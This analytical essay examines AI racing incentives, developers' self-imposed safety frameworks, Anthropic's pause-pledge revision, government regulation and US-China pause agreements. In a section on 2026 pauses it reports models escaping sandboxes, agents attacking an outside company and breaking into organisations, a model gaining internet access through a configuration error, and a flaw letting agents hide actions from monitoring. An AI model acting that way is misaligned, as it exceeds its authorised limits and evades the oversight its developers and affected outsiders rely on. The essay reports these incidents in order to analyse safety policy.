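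Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every developer publishes its findings about capability at once. No developer could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up everyone equally, so each would contribute 1/*N* of both the hazard and the progress, and the hazard externality would vanish too. The developers would voluntarily choose the common rule's slow pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan also considers only the danger of AI escaping control, and leaves out criminals who might misuse the published research.

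Requiring more safety work lowers the danger much less if developers can still choose their own speed. If every developer had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, the racing developers in Gan's model would feel safer and raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

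A common rule removes both of Gan's motives, but developers could not keep to it as a voluntary pledge. At the rule's slow pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, below the 8.3 percent a racing developer requires, so each would gain by speeding up. Gan's developers set their pace once and never respond to one another, which rules out the threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's work. Those threats can replace a government only when the hazard is high enough to worry the firms themselves. If the hazard were 1.5 percent a year in the invented example, both firms would earn more by racing, even if each could see everything the other did, and the chance of disaster would reach 14 percent within ten years. The firms would consider only their lost profits, so a public that also counted its own deaths would need a government to impose the limit.

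## How AI developers have kept and loosened their own limits

No government has imposed such a limit yet, but many developers have set limits for themselves in safety frameworks. In these, a company names the capabilities it would consider dangerous and the safeguards it would then put in place. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can revise the text when it likes.

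Several AI companies have loosened their own limits. If they did so because rivals were less careful, a common rule would remove that reason. If they no longer wanted to do what they had promised (time inconsistency), they would need an outside enforcer even without rivals. If they had learned something new, loosening the limits may have been the right decision.

### Rules for when a rival is less careful

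By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and GovAI found that at least six of these refer, openly or by implication, to what competitors do. They do so through marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI or the company's previous model, which GovAI thinks are generally sensible comparisons. The six companies below may also use other companies' models as the baseline.

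| Company | Framework | How other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival's model is highly capable and lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower the security of a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
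| Meta | February 2025 | It calls a model critical only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It counts only the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It counts only the help a model gives beyond public research and tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to loosening its limits in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act.

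Some AI developers have added or broadened clauses that let them loosen their own restrictions in response to other developers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A year later, the conduct of any developer near a threshold was enough to justify loosening. OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 and added one in 2025. Google DeepMind had none in 2024, added a broad one in February 2025 and deleted its broadest sentence that September.

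A company's promise can depend on what rivals do without being time-inconsistent, as can a government's promise to show restraint as long as its neighbours do. The companies' reasoning is also plausible, because guarding a dangerous model may protect nobody if criminals can already get a similar one elsewhere.

It is hard for AI developers to find out what their rivals have done. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold for stricter protections, but it applied them anyway. It would know far less about a competitor's model. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company that would save money by relaxing its own has a motive to believe its rivals are careless.

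### How the total grows while everyone complies

Even if companies judge their rivals perfectly, whether the total danger rises depends on how much the dangers overlap. A terrorist who needs one unguarded model gains little from a second only if he knows about the first, can easily switch to it and gets nothing extra from combining the two. GovAI calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whichever company's model gives it. Risks of losing control overlap least, because two models that might each escape are roughly twice as dangerous as one.

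If three companies each have a 0.2 percent chance a month of causing a catastrophe, their combined chance of causing one within a year is 7 percent. If one drops its safeguards and its monthly risk rises to 2 percent, the combined yearly chance rises to 25 percent. If the other two then relax their safeguards until their monthly risks reach 1.9 percent each, they are still more careful than the first, but the combined yearly chance rises to 50 percent. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully would forbid this relaxation if OpenAI recognised that the companies' risks add up.

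The total risk can grow even if every company follows its rules. For example, five companies might all follow a rule against raising the total risk by more than a tenth with any one release. If the yearly chance of catastrophe starts at 1 percent and each company releases four models that raise it by the full tenth, it ends at 6.7 percent. GovAI calls this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and it happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

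Meta's definition creates a different gap. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, a disaster that needed only one of them would have happened without the other, so neither model is critical if the definition is read literally. GovAI compares such arguments to the case of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure there, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

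A district that builds an oversized harbour still pays its share of the bill, but a company that measures itself against its rivals may treat its share of the danger as close to zero. Each limit also covers only the risk that one company adds, so no company is responsible for noticing the total risk.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

From 2023, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to stop if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

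Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole AI industry should do. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for everyone. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company commits to delaying development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

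Anthropic says it will delay in two cases. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions match theirs. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

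Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already had an escape clause, so the pledge was always conditional. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

The starting point matters because rivals are hard to observe. Suppose, as an invented example, that rivals have strong safeguards half of the time and that Anthropic can establish the facts in 40 percent of cases. Under the old arrangement, it would keep strong safeguards unless it found that rivals were careless, so it would keep them in 80 percent of cases. Under the new one, leaving aside cases where Anthropic leads, it would adopt them only if it found that rivals were careful, so in 20 percent of cases, even though rivals behave the same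 way under both.

The company's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (*Time* magazine, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Firstpost quotes another reason, that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive response.

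Gan's model only partly supports the collective action argument. In the model, when one of three developers slows down, the danger falls by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. Anthropic fears that a lone pause would make the world less safe, but that would happen only if the loss of its safety research and influence outweighed this gain. Anthropic offers no estimate of either.

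The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the change as a broken promise, and asks why any other developer should commit to something Anthropic won't. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will copy the retreat but not the new risk reports that came with it. They also argue that a company that believes in the collective action problem should be pushing harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for safety work. They add that a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else.

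They still ended up more favourable than they began, mainly because they think the new reports and a published list of safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the pledge worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. A company that left in place a pledge it would not honour would eventually have used the escape clause, and would have had good reason to argue that the extra risk was small. They preferred that the company openly admit it would not honour the pledge.

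Pressure from rivals best explains why Anthropic loosened its policy, but the company acted because it expected rivals to be careless, before any had forced it to. As late as July 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses and the rest race on, "has not yet arisen". It had known since 2023 that it would have competitors, though it had since learned how much work the safeguards took and how little regulation was coming. But it also changed its mind as the thresholds requiring expensive safeguards came closer, which is consistent with time inconsistency. The competitor clause became looser in both major revisions, in 2024 and 2026, whereas a company that was only reacting to surprises should sometimes tighten it.

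Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it has a clear lead would help distinguish the two explanations. If rivals are the whole problem, we would expect Anthropic to keep that promise once it is far ahead. But the promise is hard to test, because it applies only if the company concludes that no competitor will soon catch up.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training within a few months of the policy change, so neither always puts speed first. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of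 several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and they succeeded through previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before resuming on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during an earlier pilot review, including one that would have let agents hide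 hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

The companies made these pauses in response to new information. None had said beforehand that it would stop training for a set time if a particular event occurred. The pauses still have value, since a sensible plan changes when the facts do, but they are weak evidence that developers take into account the danger they create for others.

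Suppose an escape would cost a company 10 and outsiders another 90, and that pausing costs the company 1 a month. If the company puts the chance of an escape at 2 percent a month, its own expected loss is 0.2, so it continues. After an incident, it raises its estimate to 20 percent. Its expected loss is now 2, so it pauses, and it resumes once repairs have brought the chance below 10 percent. Someone who counted the full loss of 100 would have paused at the start and waited until the chance was below 1 percent. A company can therefore pause promptly and fix real problems while still ignoring the nine-tenths of the harm that would fall on outsiders.

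OpenAI's withheld model is slightly better evidence, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the model. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But a company might withhold an unreliable product for ordinary commercial reasons.

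The strongest case against a simple deficit bias is Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no security incident had caused the delay and that nobody had credible grounds to think one had occurred. The company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security teams and was moving more than 100 others. It also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for capability research on the next one.

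A six-week delay is small, about 8 percent of the 18-month dangerous period in the AI Futures Project's example. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. That is honest, but the company can end an experiment without breaking a promise, so outsiders will have no limit to hold it to.

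Still, Anthropic accepted this burden before a new accident and without waiting for rivals to do the same. Neither a pure common-pool model nor a pure contest model predicts that. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leading firm slows down on its own when the hazard is high enough, fits better. So does a model in which a company's leaders care about more than its profits.

### What leaders say they would do if rivals stopped

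At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if everyone paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that they suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. A month later, Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own policy.

The idea of slowing down together spread over the summer. An open letter took "Pacing the frontier" as its title. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the August lull to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the developers had not formally agreed to any such rules.

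In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than Amodei had at Davos. It argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up, partly because of new information about how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. Amodei again argued against stopping altogether, which he thought would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

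Such endorsements are easy to make, because a company that says it would stop if everyone else did never has to prove it while one competitor continues. A sincere company and one that only wants to look responsible would say the same thing, and their behavior would differ only after the others had stopped. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the developers could in theory slow down at any time, and attribute their reluctance to competition, a White House that wants to stay ahead of China, and the stock-market plans of Anthropic and OpenAI.

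Better evidence comes from comparing what a company does alone with what it asks the law to require of everyone. Anthropic's waiting period for its own models is 14 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, before a much more capable model may help to build its successor, except for safety work. A developer kept from waiting longer mainly by its rivals would make such a proposal. One that had become impatient would have no reason to want a stricter rule that also applied to it, unless it distrusted its own future decisions.

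David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, offered a less flattering explanation. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments while small ones cannot. Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier developers, which answers part of the objection. Delaying the training of a flagship model is also an odd way to gain an advantage over start-ups, though it might help win support for a law that had that effect.

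OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked on the same day for shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new step. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) says the companies are begging to be slowed down or stopped, but adds that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The developers have therefore not yet had to show whether they would obey the limits they want.

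### Better us than a less careful rival

Developers who worry about AI often defend building it by arguing that others will build it anyway, and less carefully. This argument resembles strategic debt. In both cases, the person in charge acts early and takes more than they otherwise would because they put little value on what the next person will do.

The comparison fails first because debt restrains a successor, who has to repay it, while a developer that takes risks doesn't oblige others to take fewer. Under a shared risk allowance, one developer's risk-taking would leave less for the others, so the "better us" argument would become a reason to use up the allowance quickly.

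Political parties also take turns governing, while AI developers all work at the same time. An opposition party can't spend public money, but a developer that falls behind keeps training models. So a careful developer's risk usually adds to its rivals' risk instead of replacing it.

Suppose three careless developers each create a hazard of 2 percent a month. Over 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is 66 percent. A careful fourth developer that adds only 0.5 percent a month raises it to 69 percent. Its entry makes the world safer only if it persuades the others to cut their hazards by more than a twelfth. If they cut them by a fifth, the chance falls to 61 percent. If they instead hurry because of the new competitor and their hazards rise by a tenth, the chance reaches 72 percent.

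The argument therefore depends on how a careful developer influences the others. Amodei calls the good kind of influence a "race to the top". In a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Public finance has no obvious equivalent, since a thrifty government doesn't make its successor thrifty by example.

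The blogger replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages the others to race, and that a company could set a good example from second place. This seems the better argument for influence through recruitment, because a company doesn't need the most capable model to have an attractive safety policy. It is weaker for research that requires the most capable models, and also weaker if governments listen mostly to the leading companies. Nobody seems to have measured these effects, and the calculation above shows that fairly small differences in them change the answer.

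Voters also decide who governs, but no one decides which AI developer is most careful, so each can sincerely believe that it should go first. The belief speeds up all of them, although at most one can be right. In Tan's model, likewise, players who each trust their own system more become more willing to deploy it.

A last defence is that a careful company can use its lead to slow down later. A strategic borrower has no such defence, since it never plans to save what its successor would have wasted. But slowing down uses up the lead. If the company is six months ahead and rivals keep going, it can spend about six months on safety before they catch up, and under Anthropic's policy the duty to delay ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company will also have taken extra risks to get ahead, and the systems it built along the way will still exist after the six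 months.

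## What governments gain and lose by limiting AI risk

Developers who ask for shared limits need governments to impose them, but governments have their own reasons to wait. A government gets the growth, investment and tax revenue from AI while it is in office, but the harm may come under a successor or not at all. If this electoral explanation is right, governments permit too much AI risk for much the same reason that they borrow too much.

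The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that replacing state AI laws with one national rule would bring the US government about $561 billion in extra tax revenue by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if it is right, the revenue would be roughly 0.2 percent of GDP a year, a small fraction of the expected deficit.

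### Whether the harm would arrive in time

US public debt has climbed for fifty years without forcing any president to repay it, but dangerous AI could arrive within a single term. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP also cites a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The median expert in a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026 expected a much longer wait, putting AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These are forecasts of capability, not of catastrophe, but they suggest who might be in office when the danger is greatest. The 2028 estimate falls within President Trump's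 term, which ends in January 2029, while 2050 is six presidential elections away.

Suppose that letting developers run at full speed gives a government a benefit of 1 and adds an expected harm of 3, counting harm at any date. The public would refuse. A government that counts only the harm that arrives before it leaves office would accept, unless at least a third of the expected harm fell within its term. With debt, the share of the harm that falls within the government's term is close to zero.

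A one-year delay in the dangerous period can change whether a government gains by limiting AI risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) takes the 18-month dangerous period from the AI Futures Project's example and puts three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in about the last three months. If the period began in January 2027, the whole 75 percent chance of catastrophe would fall within the current presidential term. If it began in January 2028, Gan's formulas put only about 15 of the 75 points, a fifth of the expected harm, before the change of president, so the government in the example would go ahead. Its successor would take office facing a 71 percent chance of catastrophe.

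Still, a 15 percent chance of extinction should frighten even a selfish president, because leaving office doesn't protect anyone from it. Former presidents, by contrast, never have to repay the national debt. The electoral account therefore explains carelessness about extinction only if leaders doubt the forecasts. It better explains carelessness about disasters that people would survive and a successor would have to clean up.

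Respectable forecasts range from 2028 to 2050. A government that would rather not act on AI can therefore choose a late one, much as euro-area governments chose optimistic growth forecasts.

### What voters have asked for

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That may be right, but the poll combined two subjects, so someone worried about a nearby data centre could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The president's party also usually loses seats at midterms.

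Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nobody has shown that the bill helped him win the primary, but opposing the White House on AI clearly didn't stop him from winning it.

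If voters punish governments for permitting danger, elections would correct the bias instead of causing it. But they might also produce the wrong remedy. IFP worries that public anger could lead to blanket bans on new data centres, which would slow useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

Congress is moving slowly. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said of limits on the most capable models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues say the new version would add audits and disclosure for AI that helps to build its successors. As described so far, the bill would give the government more information about the danger but would not cap it.

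### A voluntary accord and a postponed law

On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for new limits and said that he was enough of a guardrail himself, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. Press reports from that week said that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

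The electoral account predicts an agreement like this one, which lets a president take credit for acting on safety without giving up any growth. But a president who sincerely thought the danger was small and wanted a precaution that required little sacrifice might sign the same agreement. Gan's model of the race implies that the agreement would not slow developers down in either case.

Trump's later statements are clearer. At the November summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology almost completely good and said people had to watch it and be careful.

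In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the most capable ones. Days earlier, on 27 July, a law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The first of these duties would otherwise have applied on 2 August.

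The European Union postponed the duties six days before they were due to apply. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay still looks like time inconsistency, since the legislators who chose the date in 2024 presumably meant it. But the postponed duties have little to do with catastrophe, and the Union kept its power to fine developers over catastrophic risks. Using that power would slow European growth fairly little, because most of those developers are American.

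### Why a single state passes a law

Illinois, California and New York have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. But the common-pool account seems to predict that Illinois legislators would leave others to deal with a worldwide danger if they cared only about their own residents, who make up about 4 percent of the US population and less than 0.2 percent of the world's.

States have passed AI laws despite federal resistance. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Six months later, states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

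Counting the laws' costs as well as their benefits mostly resolves the puzzle. In an invented example, a law that makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents prevents harm worth 100 across the country and costs the developers 10. Illinois gets about 4 of the benefit but bears only about 0.4 of the cost, because the developers' owners and customers live all over the country. California has about 12 percent of the population and many of the developers. Even if it bears half of the cost, it gains 12 and loses 5. Unlike the districts' harbours, a transparency law spreads its benefits across the country as well as its costs, so even a small state can gain more than it loses.

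In the same example, no state would limit the speed of AI development. Suppose a strict limit would prevent harm worth 100 and cost 60. The country would gain a net 40, but California would receive 12 of the benefit and bear 30 of the cost. Illinois would gain if it could impose the limit, but a developer could stop serving customers there and continue at the same speed.

The laws the states have passed fit this prediction. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as an emerging consensus and asks Congress to build on them, with published safety frameworks, yearly independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Under its proposal, a federal agency would test the most capable models before release but could not block them, and Congress would override state laws on the same risks. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption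 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Fiefia wants states to keep most of their powers, but he too would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

States may also legislate because voters want protection from harms that affect them or their families directly. Fiefia's bill included child-safety plans for chatbots alongside its rules on severe risks, and a legislator can support it because of the child-safety plans.

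### Countries drawing on one allowance

Washington can set binding limits for every American developer but not for foreign ones. Economists dispute how much one country's borrowing harms its neighbours in the fiscal models, but an AI catastrophe could harm every country, so each country's developers would draw on a single worldwide allowance.

Suppose the world accepted a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If Chinese developers were going to use 0.1, American developers would have 0.41 left. If the Chinese developers sped up and used 0.3, a shared limit would leave the Americans 0.21, but under the AI Futures Project's domestic proposal, the United States would loosen its limit. If American hazard then rose to 0.5, the total would be 0.8 and the chance of catastrophe 55 percent. Developers' own clauses about careless rivals also loosen limits when rivals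 take more risk.

A country that fears losing its lead has some reason to respond this way, but Gan's paper shows that the lead gives it more time than it might think. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

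months, where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and slows down. If diffusion initially gives it four times as much progress as its own research, catching up takes twice as long as the lead suggests. A leader six months ahead could therefore stop for about a year.

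How a government uses that time matters a great deal. The table gives Gan's estimates of the worldwide chance of catastrophe when the leading country restrains its developers and the follower keeps racing. The middle column assumes the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the final capability level, for example because it uses its AI to defend everyone. The last column assumes the follower carries on after that point.

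| Leader's policy | Danger ends with first arrival | Follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

A monthly cap lowers the danger from the leader's own developers from 75 to 65 percent, but in the middle column it makes the world less safe. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, so two countries have very dangerous systems at the same time. A fixed limit on the computing power used for research avoids this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

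The AI Futures Project expects domestic limits to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. In Gan's model, which includes this effect, a monthly cap still raises total risk. This result is a reason for caution about monthly caps in particular, and it depends on Gan's assumption that the follower's safety research goes at half the leader's speed.

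### Why a long pause becomes harder to keep

If both countries pause together, neither gives up its position. In Gan's model, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the danger ends with the first arrival. If the follower carries on afterwards, the chance is still 79 percent.

Each country would still be tempted to restart in secret. The leader is safe only if it can detect a restart and respond before the follower catches up. The time it has to do this shrinks during the pause, even though neither country has visibly advanced, because both keep adding chips. A follower that cheats in the second year has the same gap to close as one that cheats on the first day, but far more computing power.

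Gan puts invented values on the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time. A 32 percent chance of being discovered in time is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as pausing. Inspectors who have twelve months can reach 32 percent with modest effort, but if they have six, they need about twice as much. Each country pays for the inspections, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain if both pause instead of racing.

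| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | No |

The two countries would pay for at most about 5.6 percent a month, so in this example the agreement is worth keeping for only about 19 months. The AI Futures Project's international plan includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

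Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery, the agreement lasts less than 11 months. An agreement that also made the follower match the leader's safety research would last about 25 months, since pausing would then be safer and worth more to both. If the follower is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement holds even on the first day.

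The dates come from made-up values, as Gan says, but the window shrinks because computing power grows. A pause that also froze the number of chips would stop the shrinking, but both countries would then give up growth in ordinary AI services as well, which would make the pause much more expensive.

It is less certain that a secret advance would win anything. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule with more computing power and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating and the shrinking window is much less important. Gan's dates apply when a temporary lead is itself valuable, perhaps because a country could use it for cyberattacks.

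The threat to resume racing can also fail to deter cheating. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and the rival may know it. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks instead of the milder invented ones, an agreement holds only from about month 6, when safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, until month 10.

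### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' statements, which differ only in what they call the technology. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and allow the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

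Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement. Neither has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange as a separate meeting. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

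China and the United States have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit how fast they advance in AI. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A country that is behind gives up less by asking for shared restraint, so his request is weak evidence of what China would accept.

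Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Such controls strain the relationship an agreement depends on, but in Gan's model they would also make an agreement last longer. In the model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives the leader another month and a half to respond.

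### When permitting the risk may be right

A government that doesn't restrict AI developers may simply think the benefits justify the risk. Suppose advanced AI would eventually halve the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, about 0.4 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Gan's twelve-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 51 percentage points when the danger ends with the first arrival. A president who agrees with the experts who put the total danger below 0.01 percent would be right to refuse any delay.

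IFP takes a middle position. It finds good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It proposes that the government set thresholds now and, if developers cross them, slow down only the riskiest research.

Fear of a rival can also be reasonable. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. Gan's table supports him if the danger continues after the leader finishes, because a year's pause would then use up the whole American lead and lower the worldwide chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. If the danger ends when the leader finishes, the same pause cuts the chance from 80 to 29 percent, and fear of China is then a reason to restart after a year but not to refuse to pause.

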